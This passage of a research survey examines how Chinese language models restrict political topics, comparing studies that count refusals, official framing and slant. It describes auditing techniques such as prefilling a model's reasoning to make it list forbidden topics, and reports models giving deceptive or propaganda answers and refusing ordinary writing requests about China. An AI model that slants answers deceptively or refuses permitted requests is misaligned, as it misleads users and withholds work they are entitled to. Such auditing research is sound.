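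For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) started with 1,965 deleted articles from the archive and reduced their subjects to 96 categories. They gathered questions about these categories from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 in English.

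Removing unsafe questions was important. Naseh and colleagues had found an existing set of 1,156 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. Many were harmful requests that happened to mention China. An auditor who used that set without a comparison model would mistake ordinary safety training for Chinese censorship.

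The set of 10,030 questions includes only those that R1 censored, so it can't show how often R1 censors a topic. To measure that, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each category. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% in 86 categories. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

Of R1's censored answers to the 10,030 questions, 97.3% were stock statements of the official position and 2.7% were refusals. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. In both kinds of censored answer, R1 left the space for its reasoning empty.

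### Why the two results differ

The main results that Naseh and colleagues report in *R1dacted* are for R1 itself. Qiu and colleagues mistakenly suggest that Naseh and colleagues found more censorship because they tested "distilled" models, which are smaller models that learn by imitating R1's output. Naseh and colleagues did also test DeepSeek's six distilled models, but these censored at most 0.3% of the questions, so very little of R1's censorship passed to them.

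The choice of topics is a better explanation. Naseh and colleagues selected categories that were common in the archive and politically sensitive. Qiu and colleagues used every topic they found, including 103 about COVID-19 and public health and 87 about culture, education and society. Censors may have deleted a single article about a school because of one paragraph, without objecting to discussion of the school.

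Naseh and colleagues also define censorship differently, counting official statements that the relevance score would miss. This can't be the whole explanation, because R1 wrote out its reasoning for all 634 topics that received a proper reply from DeepSeek's API, so by their definition it censored none of them. Either R1 does not restrict most of the archive's topics, or a request to "comment on this social issue" is less likely to trigger the trained response than a pointed question. Either way, an auditor who labelled every topic in the archive as restricted would get many labels wrong.

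Two studies also differ on how DeepSeek restricts answers in Chinese. Pan and Xu recorded refusals for 36% of their prompts. When Naseh and colleagues translated their own questions into Chinese, R1 still censored its answers to 99.6% of them, but almost never by refusing. Pan and Xu used an API, so a filter may have produced some of the refusals they counted. The studies also used different prompts, and neither tested the other's.

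### Chinese models in 2026

Newer tests still find large differences between Chinese models and others, but refusal is no longer the main form of restriction for most companies.

On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time. Otherwise, they repeated the official position, changed the subject or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

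For comparison, Mistral Small, from France, gave balanced answers 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5, from the American company Anthropic, did so 70% of the time. Models from outside China also gave unbalanced answers, so an unbalanced answer from a Chinese model is not always the result of Chinese rules. Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and competes with Chinese developers.

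Ozerov reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 after asking Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Ozerov scored each answer for "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1. Readers can choose whether a refusal counts as 0, counts as +1 or is left out. This choice affects how the models rank, especially those that refuse often, such as DeepSeek's.

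Lean is also a broader measure than restriction, because it covers opinions about government authority as well as facts. An answer can favour a government without withholding anything. Some models from outside China also occasionally repeated official Chinese positions.

The setting of a question changed the results. Telling a model it was running inside a US company generally reduced its lean, as did running Chinese models in software for coding agents. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, scores sometimes changed substantially, and more models reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Two audits of the same weights could therefore disagree because one used a chat prompt and the other a form.

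Some restrictions go beyond what the documented rules require. CEIAS asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country they were asked about. An auditor working from a Chinese keyword list would have no reason to label a question about another country's opposition as restricted.

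### What a refusal count misses

Yang and colleagues' results for four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models are the clearest evidence that a model can become more restrictive while refusing fewer requests. Most of the rise in official framing came with the two newest generations.

| Generation | Refused | Official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
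| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

An answer can belong to both categories, so the total share of restricted answers lies between the larger of the two figures and their sum. That range is 9.0% to 13.8% for the oldest model and 33.0% to 37.6% for the newest. A test that counted only refusals would have detected at least 65% of the restricted answers from the oldest model, but at most 14% from the newest. Restriction would have appeared to fall by half, although it more than doubled.

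If a model gives slanted answers instead of refusing, the documented rules would look wrong to an auditor who counts only refusals as restrictions. Suppose an auditor uses a keyword list to predict that models will restrict questions about detention in Xinjiang. An older model refuses to answer, as predicted. A newer one describes the camps as vocational training centres, and the auditor scores this as a normal answer. The auditor might then decide that the rule had expired or that the company had ignored it.

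How often a model restricts these topics also depends on how it is asked. Yang and colleagues found official framing in 9.8% of answers when they showed a model a picture and asked for a description, and in 36.5% when they named the same subject in text and asked for an introduction. Refusals rose from 1.4% to 25.0%. A model that fails to recognise a person in a photograph would have no reason to restrict its answer, so a test that relied on pictures could miss much of the policy.

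The Qwen results are somewhat uncertain because the newest model is larger than the oldest and has a different architecture, and four generations are too few for a statistically significant trend. Other Chinese developers may not be replacing refusals with official framing. DeepSeek's R1 mostly gave official statements in early 2025, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro refused most of Aleph Alpha's questions in 2026, although these results come from different tests.

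### Censored training text as a rival explanation

A model might also repeat the official position because it learned from censored text, even if its developer never trained it to do so. This would explain some of the behaviour even if there were no content rules for AI. Two studies found this kind of influence in models built outside China.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, asked popular models the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese characters. The words and grammar are identical, but simplified characters are standard in mainland China, where the state censors what people write online. To compare the answers, Ahmed and colleagues built a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored text with 91% accuracy.

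Ahmed and colleagues found signs of censorship in every model they tested. When they asked about Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described music, handicrafts and festivals, and then mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When they asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. The censorship probably comes from the models' training text. The researchers looked for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training, and found 325.

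*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of a public training dataset with news that the state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with this news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by blocking those sites.

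They then took Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news about similar events, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time.

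Commercial models show a pattern that fits this result. Fortune (2026) reports that when the researchers asked the same political questions in both languages, the Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers also found more favourable answers in the languages of other countries where the state controls the media. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive, since each has other possible explanations, but that media control best explains all of them together.

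These findings make it hard to attribute every favourable answer from a Chinese model to a deliberate policy. They explain refusals much less well. News articles do not contain refusals from an AI assistant. The GPT models in Pan and Xu's test had also probably learned from some of the same censored websites, yet they almost never refused.

R1's tendency to skip its reasoning is even harder to attribute to censored news, because DeepSeek taught the model to reason during post-training. Naseh and colleagues also gave their 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training. V3 answered 12.9% of them with official statements and refused 0.5%. These figures exaggerate the difference between the models, because Naseh and colleagues had kept only questions that R1 censored. But R1 also censored nearly all of the new questions in most categories, so selection is unlikely to explain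 most of the difference. The difference therefore suggests that much of R1's policy came from later training.

### What the language and topic comparisons can show

Pan and Xu used two comparisons to test whether training text could explain their results. The first compared refusals in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese. They did, but that difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

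Other researchers have found larger language effects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that 15 of 17 models took measurably different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Lim and Röttger, in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared American and Chinese models on issues involving both countries and found that language generally had a stronger effect than the model's origin. Yang and colleagues found official framing in 5.9% of English answers and 16.0% of Chinese answers, and every model used it more in Chinese.

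These results may conflict less than they seem, because Pan and Xu's language comparison measures refusals and the others mostly measure positions or framing. If models learn slant mainly from pretraining text and refusals mainly from post-training, language should affect slant more than refusals. Yang and colleagues' refusal rates, which were slightly lower in Chinese than in English, are consistent with this. But a developer could also train a model to follow the official line more closely in Chinese. Yang and colleagues therefore say that a language effect can't separate the influence of pretraining from that of post-training.

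Pan and Xu also compared responses to the 30 less sensitive prompts. The Chinese models refused these much less often than the full set, and the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was smaller. This is good evidence against general explanations, such as weaker technology or different customers, because those should affect harmless political questions too.

Worse performance on the more sensitive prompts is weaker evidence against censored training text, because censorship is also selective. The Chinese web contains a great deal about Xi Jinping's career and very little about mass detention in Xinjiang, so a model trained on it could do well on the less sensitive prompts and badly on the others even if its developer had added no restrictions. The same objection applies to Yang and colleagues' finding that Chinese models showed more official framing than other models, by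 12.5 percentage points on highly sensitive images but only 3.2 points on less sensitive ones.

The data allow a rough estimate of how much the training text might matter. With Chinese prompts, official framing appeared in 18.7% of answers from Chinese models and 6.4% of answers from non-Chinese models. If the 6.4% reflects the effect of training text alone, that text could account for about a third of the Chinese models' rate. The true share could be higher, because Chinese developers may train on more Chinese text. The estimate is also uncertain because it relies on only two non-Chinese models, and the second AI rater found a much smaller gap between the two groups.

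### What comparisons between models can't settle

Pan and Xu describe their study as observational, meaning they compared existing models without changing how companies trained them. All Chinese developers that offer chatbots to the public work under the Interim Measures, so they can't be compared with similar Chinese companies that don't. Few models date from before August 2023, and those differ from later ones in many other ways.

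Even clear evidence that a restriction came from post-training would not show who wanted it. A company might train its model to avoid discussing Xinjiang because the regulator told it to, because it guessed what the regulator would want, or because it feared complaints from customers. The model could give the same answer in all three cases.

A model can also acquire restrictions from another model. Jarvis AI reports that Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 training examples generated with DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million in total. This explanation is unproven, but an experiment by Naseh and colleagues makes it more plausible. They added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The resulting model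 censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and also began to censor other sensitive subjects. However, the censored answers made up about 3% of the training examples in that experiment, while the examples generated with DeepSeek and Qwen made up about 0.04% of Nemotron's.

Experiments have shown that state-scripted news and a few censored answers can each change a model, but they haven't shown how much each contributed to a particular company's product. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help measure this if the developer released both versions, and the developer's training data would help even more.

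An auditor does not always need to know what caused a model's slant. If a model consistently describes detention camps as training centres, an audit that reports this is correct whether the model learned it from newspapers or from its developer's examples. The cause matters when the auditor uses a documented rule to predict behaviour, because a rule for AI companies can't predict a slant that the model picked up from the web. It also matters when the auditor claims that the developer intended the slant.

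## Do models separate collective action from criticism?

In the early 2010s, Chinese censors deleted posts about collective action far more often than posts that merely criticised the government. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether language models make the same distinction. They found that Chinese models refuse requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the user supports the government. But the models also refuse a lot of criticism that would not help anyone organise, and the published rates imply that they refuse most of it when the subject is China.

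### The predictions and the models

Liu and colleagues made five predictions:

1. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models is larger for political requests than for other harmful requests.
2. Chinese models refuse more often when a request concerns China than when the same request concerns another country.
3. They refuse help with organising more often than help with expressing an opinion, whichever side the user is on.
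4. They also refuse much criticism that involves no organising, because a company risks more by answering than by refusing.
5. Many refusals give way when someone rewords the request.

The fifth prediction held, and the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

Five of the ten models were Chinese (DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen2.5-7B) and five were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B). Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were small models with published weights. Each model received each request once, with its reasoning mode off. The experiments could not distinguish refusals that come from a model's weights from those that come from a service filter.

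The evidence for the first prediction is weak. It comes from 58 pairs of harmful requests, each pairing a political request, such as one about rigging an election, with a nonpolitical one that was about as harmful. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and all of the others, while the American models refused 64.7% and 94.3%. The gap between the two groups was 24.1 percentage points for political requests and 5.7 for the rest, a difference of 18.4 points. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a difference at least this large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, the difference disappears.

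### How the requests differ

The next three predictions are tested on a separate set of 216 political requests about 18 policies, ranging from the minimum wage to protest permits. Each policy appears in 12 versions (2 × 2 × 3), which vary in whether the user wants to organise people or write something alone, whether the user supports or opposes the policy, and whether the cities named are in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

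Every request comes from "an ordinary citizen". An organising request might ask for help with "a coordinated, peaceful and lawful strike" in two cities, including recruiting residents to take part at the same time. Depending on the policy, the action is a strike, boycott, petition, public meeting, sit-in or protest. The matching writing request asks for help expressing the user's own view in a carefully researched brief for local newspapers. Because the organisers are private citizens, the requests that support the government provide direct evidence, which the studies of deleted posts mostly lacked.

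The requests differ between places only in the names of the cities and the government, and their average length stays at about 55 words. The fictional places, such as Riverton and Oakvale, test whether naming a location matters in itself. Twelve more requests about harmless community activities, such as a charity book drive or a tree-planting day, test whether models object to organising in general.

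One weakness is that some of the writing requests still name the action, for example by calling a newspaper article a "strike brief" or a "boycott brief". A filter that reacts to the word "strike" would block both versions of the request, which would look like a restriction on criticism. Results for each type of action would show how much this matters, but Liu and colleagues report only the combined rates.

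### The same request in China and elsewhere

The table shows how often each group refused the English requests.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | Organising | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Chinese models refused requests about China 62 percentage points more often than the same requests about a foreign democracy. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in a Chinese one. Naming a foreign place instead of a fictional one had little effect on refusals. The two rates were close, and a statistical test indicated that any true difference was smaller than 10 points.

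This is strong evidence that the models treat Chinese politics as a special case. The wording was otherwise the same, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the gap. Human coders who scored a sample of the answers found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign democracies, so errors by the AI raters can't explain it either.

American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, although the gap was much smaller. All the foreign cities in the test were in democracies, so the results can't show whether the models were reacting to China or to authoritarian countries in general.

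### Organising compared with criticism

Combining the three kinds of place gives four refusal rates for the Chinese models.

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government | Effect of opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing alone** | 23.6% | 41.7% | +18.1 |
| **Organising others** | 53.7% | 65.7% | +12.0 |
| **Effect of organising** | +30.1 | +24.0 | |

The effect of organising, averaged over the two figures in the bottom row, is about 27 points. The effect of opposing the government, averaged over the two figures in the right-hand column, is about 15 points, so organising mattered more by about 12 points.

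The models refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government and 41.7% of requests to write in opposition to it. This is the most useful comparison, because models that were simply suppressing criticism should refuse the writing more often. The result supports the main claim of the collective-action theory, that organising is sensitive even when it favours the government.

The models' behavior fits two other parts of the theory less well. Whether a post supported or opposed the government hardly affected whether censors deleted it, but the models' refusal rates differed by 15 points depending on the user's side. Censors also left most criticism online, whereas the models refused 42% of the requests to write it. They refused only about 4% of the matching requests about community activities, so they were not simply refusing research and writing tasks.

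### What the averages hide about China

The 42% figure understates how often the models refuse criticism of China, because two thirds of the requests used to calculate it concern other places. Liu and colleagues don't report the four rates for China alone, but the published figures limit what those rates could be.

Half of the requests about China were for organising and half were for writing. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of them overall, so even if they refused every organising request, they must have refused at least 72% of the writing requests. By the same reasoning, calculated separately for criticism and support, they refused at least 74% of requests for writing that criticised Chinese policies and at least 44% of requests for writing that supported them.

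An auditor who followed the theory would label all of these writing requests unrestricted. That label would be wrong for roughly three quarters or more of the critical requests.

These limits also affect the finding about organising. If the models refused at least 72% of the writing requests about China, organising can have raised the refusal rate there by at most 28 points. For the average effect across all places to be 27 points, it must have raised the rate outside China by at least 26 points. Liu and colleagues expected a model that follows the Chinese state's concerns to be most sensitive to organising within China, but the effect there could have been at most about 2 points larger than elsewhere. The models may already have been refusing so many requests about China that organising could not add much.

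The American models come closer to the pattern the theory predicts. Nearly all of their refusals were of requests to organise in China. They refused about 45% of those but less than 2% of the requests to write about Chinese policies. However, across all places, they refused requests to organise against a government more often than requests to organise in support of one (about 22% versus 8%).

### Differences between the Chinese models

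The averages also combine four models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Effect of organising, all places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |

DeepSeek refused much more often when a request mentioned China, but organising made no difference to its refusal rate. Doubao had the largest organising effect, but almost none of it can have come from requests about China, because Doubao refused 71 of those 72 requests. Its effect on the other requests must therefore have been more than 70 points. Doubao raises the group's average, but its result does not show that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse requests about organising in China. The average effect for the other three models is about 20 points.

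The predicted pattern is most plausible for Qwen, which answered almost 30% of the requests about China and so could have been refusing mainly the ones about organising.

The organising effect has a published standard error of 3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 33 points. This reflects only the variation between the 18 policies. Treating the four models as a sample of Chinese models gives a rough interval of −10 to +64 points. The data show that some Chinese models refuse organising more than opinion, but four models are too few to establish that this is true of Chinese models in general.

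The comparison with community activities is uncertain for the same reason. Organising a harmless event raised refusals by 8 percentage points, or only two answers out of 24. The effect was 19 points larger for political requests, but that difference is not statistically significant in the test that accounts for there being only four models (*p* = 0.26).

### The same test in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The effect of organising barely changed, at 29 to 30 points, and opposing the government again added 15 points. The gap between China and foreign democracies shrank to about 18 points.

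Part of the reason is that in Chinese the models more often deflected instead of openly refusing, especially when a request concerned China. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap between places to 32 points but barely changes the effect of organising, at 27 points. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore measure the models' sensitivity to organising fairly well but miss much of their sensitivity to China.

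Even the wider gap is about half as large as the English one. Without separate refusal rates for each place, it is hard to tell whether the models became more lenient about China in Chinese or stricter about everywhere else. The scores are also preliminary, because Liu and colleagues had not yet resolved the disagreements between their two AI raters.

### Can the models tell the difference?

A model might refuse to help with criticism because it can't distinguish criticism from organising. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese but asked them to classify each one by its collective-action potential instead of helping with it. They phrased the question in two ways and collected 1,824 classifications in total.

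DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95.2% of the political writing requests, 99.8% of the organising requests and all of the requests about community activities. Yet they had refused about a fifth of the requests they classified as not mobilising anyone. The refusal figure is provisional because it compares classifications in Chinese with refusals in English, and because Kimi's component is too low to be consistent with its other published rates.

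The results make it unlikely that these three models refuse criticism because they can't distinguish it from collective action. But the classification task was easy. Every political organising request asks for help to "organize" something and recruit residents, so a model could classify it from a few words. The test also doesn't show that a model uses this distinction when responding to a request. It may refuse because the request concerns Chinese politics, regardless of what the user wants to do.

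Doubao, by contrast, refused 62 of its 432 political classifications, and 61 of those refusals were for requests to organise in China. It refused each of the 36 such requests at least once, including the 18 that supported the government. It refused only one of the 72 classifications of writing requests about China and no classifications of requests about community activities.

Doubao came closest in the study to matching the collective-action theory when it only had to read and classify a request. It separated organising from opinion almost perfectly and ignored which side the user was on. But its refusals used a standard sentence, and Doubao's service filter is known to send blocking messages that look like ordinary replies. The rule may therefore be in the filter instead of the model's weights.

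### Why the models restrict criticism as well

There are three main explanations for why the models refuse criticism. Developers may be cautious because the law punishes forbidden answers more than unnecessary refusals. Safety training meant to prevent unrest may have made the models more likely to refuse political requests in general. Or the Chinese state may now be less tolerant of criticism than it was in 2011, in which case the models are following its current policy.

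General safety training can explain some of the refusals to help people organise, since American models and the two small open-weight models refused such requests too. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found similar caution in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, the Board asked ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. It turned off the filters offered by the cloud services that hosted the models. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about five countries that punish political criticism, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about five freer places.

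DeepSeek's models were not unusual in this test. R1 refused 30% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 4% of the others, while the American model Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%. Overall, the models refused flyers more often than poems. When Claude Opus 4 declined to write a flyer criticising the Chinese government, its response mentioned the risk to individuals and the flyer's use in protests. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it refused, and says it could not determine the cause of the pattern.

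These results suggest that some of the effect of naming China may come from broader caution about authoritarian countries. Liu and colleagues could test this by adding cities in Saudi Arabia or Cambodia. If Chinese models refused requests about those cities as often as requests about China, Chinese regulation would be a less convincing explanation.

But this general caution can't easily explain why models refused writing requests. The Chinese models refused at least 72% of those about China, whereas the American models refused less than 2% of them. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two small open-weight models, refused at most a third of the writing requests about China, even if it accounted for all of the pair's refusals. The newer Chinese services are much stricter, although the difference could come from their filters, their size or changes in training.

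Censored training text could slant what a model writes, but it would not explain why a model declines to write about the minimum wage.

The requests to write in support of the government help distinguish legal caution from a change in state policy. A state that had become less tolerant of criticism would have no reason to suppress an article supporting its pension reform. Yet the Chinese models refused at least 44% of the supportive writing requests about China. This is consistent with a company finding it safer to avoid Chinese politics than to judge each request. The comparison is imperfect because every writing request also asks the model to answer opposing arguments fairly, so even a supportive article would have to mention some criticism.

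The companies' own decisions also seem to affect how often their models refuse. All the companies work under the same national rules, but Qwen refused 71% of the requests about China and Doubao refused 99%.

The main problem with this explanation is that TC260's current standard also discourages over-refusal, so a model that refused to discuss pension reform would seem to violate it. But if companies write their own test questions, they may see little risk in refusing requests that those questions don't cover.

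The same standard is some evidence that state policy has changed. Its ban on harming the national image has no exception for criticism that is unlikely to lead to collective action. But opposing a tax reform does not obviously harm the national image, and the standard does not show how censors now treat such criticism on social media. King, Pan and Roberts ran their experiment in 2013, more than a decade before the models were tested. Researchers could get current evidence by submitting the articles that users asked for to Chinese platforms and recording which ones the censors remove. The models' refusals would be in line with current policy if most of the critical articles were removed, but if most stayed online, the companies would be restricting more than the censors do.

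## Finding restricted topics without a list

Pan and Xu, Naseh and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all chose their topics before they questioned a model, so they could find restrictions only on those topics. Rager and colleagues tried to work without a list. They call this task refusal discovery, and its goal is to find every topic the model refuses. Their method, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, gets a model to name topics it might refuse and then tests whether it refuses them.

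The idea grew out of the experiment in which Rager and Bau wrote the first words of DeepSeek R1's reasoning. In the same post, they asked R1 about the Tiananmen protests and began its reasoning as if it were recalling subjects it should not mention. R1 continued with a list of seven, including Falun Gong, Taiwanese independence and Uyghur separatism. In Chinese, it listed five much broader categories, such as misconduct by the government or the Party. Rager and Bau cautioned that they did not fully understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour. A model trained on text about Chinese censorship could list all these subjects without refusing to discuss any of them, so the crawler tests each one.

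### How the crawler works

The crawler repeats four steps:

1. **Generate candidates.** It gives the model a seed topic and writes the opening of the model's reasoning, so that the model seems to be partway through recalling what it should avoid. The model then continues the list. If the model does not reason before answering, the crawler writes the opening of the answer instead. The first seed is just the phrase "a sensitive topic".
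2. **Remove duplicates.** It compares the candidates' wording and their meaning, and drops those it already has. Rager and colleagues set the cut-off for similar meanings using 154 pairs of topics that they had labelled by hand.
3. **Test for refusal.** A language model turns each candidate into requests for help, and the crawler sends these to the model under test. A topic counts as forbidden if the model refuses at least three of six attempts.
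4. **Reuse the finds.** Each forbidden topic becomes a new seed.

At first, Rager and colleagues tested candidates by putting them into a fixed question. This worked for topics such as fraud but missed refusals that depend on how the user asks, including refusals of incomplete requests. Having a model write a natural request solved much of this problem. If the candidate contains Chinese characters, the request is in Chinese.

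The three-of-six rule favours topics that the model refuses consistently. If the attempts are independent, a topic passes the test 98% of the time when the model refuses it on 80% of attempts, 66% of the time when it refuses on 50%, and 10% of the time when it refuses on 20%. The rule excludes most accidental refusals, but also many weak restrictions.

The position of the inserted text also matters. Rager and colleagues tried five positions on a model from Perplexity. Inserting the text at the start of the reasoning worked best, revealing 16 of 17 groups of topics. It missed Chinese historical events, which some of the other positions revealed, so an auditor looking for Chinese censorship should try more than one position.

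### Calibration on Tulu 3

Tulu 3's safety-training data are public, so researchers can check the topics an audit finds against them. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 31 of the 36 topics in the data, according to the paper's abstract. The results section gives a recall of 0.83, or 30 topics. Asking the model directly what it refuses, in many different wordings, reached a recall of 0.77, or 28 topics, with fewer prompts.

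The result shows that the crawler can recover most of a known list. Its lead of two or three topics is too small to show that it is better for a model like Tulu 3, which will describe most of its restrictions when asked.

It also provides little evidence about political censorship. Eleven of the 36 topics are requests that treat the model as a person, such as by asking it to describe a dream. Nine more are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. The rest are mostly ordinary safety subjects such as violence, fraud and privacy, which developers have little reason to make a model hide.

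### The crawl of a DeepSeek model

The crawler's advantage was much clearer on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Rager and colleagues sorted the refused topics into groups, 21 of which cover ordinary subjects such as weapons, harassment and medical advice. Direct questioning found all 21 but missed Taiwan and Xinjiang, human rights, sensitive historical events, censorship and the Chinese political system, all of which the crawler found. The crawler found refusals in 11 of the 12 groups sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, missing only COVID-19.

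Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek started from, answered requests about Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, as did Claude Haiku 3.5. These refusals therefore most likely came from DeepSeek's additional training.

This result seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek's distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the questions they were asked. Language may explain the difference. Naseh and colleagues asked their questions in English, but most of the topics Rager and colleagues publish from this crawl are in Chinese, so the crawler would have tested those topics in Chinese. Nobody has checked this explanation by asking the model the same questions in both languages.

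Rager and colleagues relied on two 2024 reports for an outside account of Chinese censorship, one by Freedom House and one published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. They preferred recent reports because the subjects that could lead to collective action change over time. They calculated recall only for Tulu 3, so the 11 groups show what the crawler found but not what share of the documented restrictions it recovered. King, Pan and Roberts tested and rejected the explanation that criticism of the state is a main cause of censorship, but Rager and colleagues cite them as having identified it as one.

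### Censorship that returned after compression

Rager and colleagues also crawled R1-1776-70B, which Perplexity had retrained to remove DeepSeek's censorship. They used its compressed form, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed model refused requests in 10 of the 12 Chinese political groups.

They then gave 50 prompts from that crawl to the full-precision model, which censored its answers far less. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and apologised, while the full-precision model described the protests and the crackdown.

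A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model during development but was serving the compressed one to customers through its public API. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Perplexity's training may have suppressed the refusals without removing what produced them. Compression rounds every weight slightly, and that small change may have been enough to bring the refusals back. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, an auditor needs to test the exact version that people use.

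### What the crawler can miss

The crawler counts only refusals. When Rager and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model about Taiwan, it sometimes called the island "an inalienable part of China", which the refusal test treats as a normal answer. This gap is serious for newer models. In *Telling FIBS*, a judge model graded 69% of Kimi K3's answers to questions on censored political topics as deceptive, even with refusals excluded. A crawl could therefore make it look as if Kimi K3 discusses those topics freely.

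One fix is to keep the crawler's way of generating topics but score the answers differently. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) evaluates every answer separately for refusals and selective omissions. An auditor could do the same for each candidate topic, although omissions and slant are much harder to score reliably than refusals.

For models that show their reasoning, an empty reasoning section is another clue. In a set of 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, half of them refusals, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning. But only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals, so about 96 of the 150 other answers lacked reasoning too. Some of these were short, harmless replies, and others were longer answers that followed official Chinese positions. Checking these answers by hand could therefore reveal some of the slant that the refusal test misses.

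Rules about viewpoints are also difficult to identify, because the crawler does not test whether the model refuses the opposite view as well. The crawl of DeepSeek-R1-70B returned "negative criticisms involving Chinese leaders" as a forbidden topic, which suggests a rule against criticism. If the model also refused to praise the same leaders, the restriction would be on the subject.

The crawler has a similar problem with types of request. Its prompts request help with a topic in general, so a model that explains a protest law but won't draft a protest leaflet could pass. The crawler would find this restriction only if the model listed leaflets as a candidate. The Tulu 3 test shows that models can name some restricted types of request, but those were much simpler than the distinction between organising and criticism.

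The crawler's most basic limit is that it can find only topics the model puts into words. Training can teach a model to refuse a subject without teaching it to describe the rule. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sets out a way to measure this. The model predicts whether it will refuse a request, then receives the same request in a new conversation. The 300 basic requests cover subjects such as weapons, drugs and fraud, but an auditor could instead use topics from documented Chinese censorship rules. The crawler would be most likely to miss topics the model refuses after predicting it would help.

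### Scoring a crawl against a documented list

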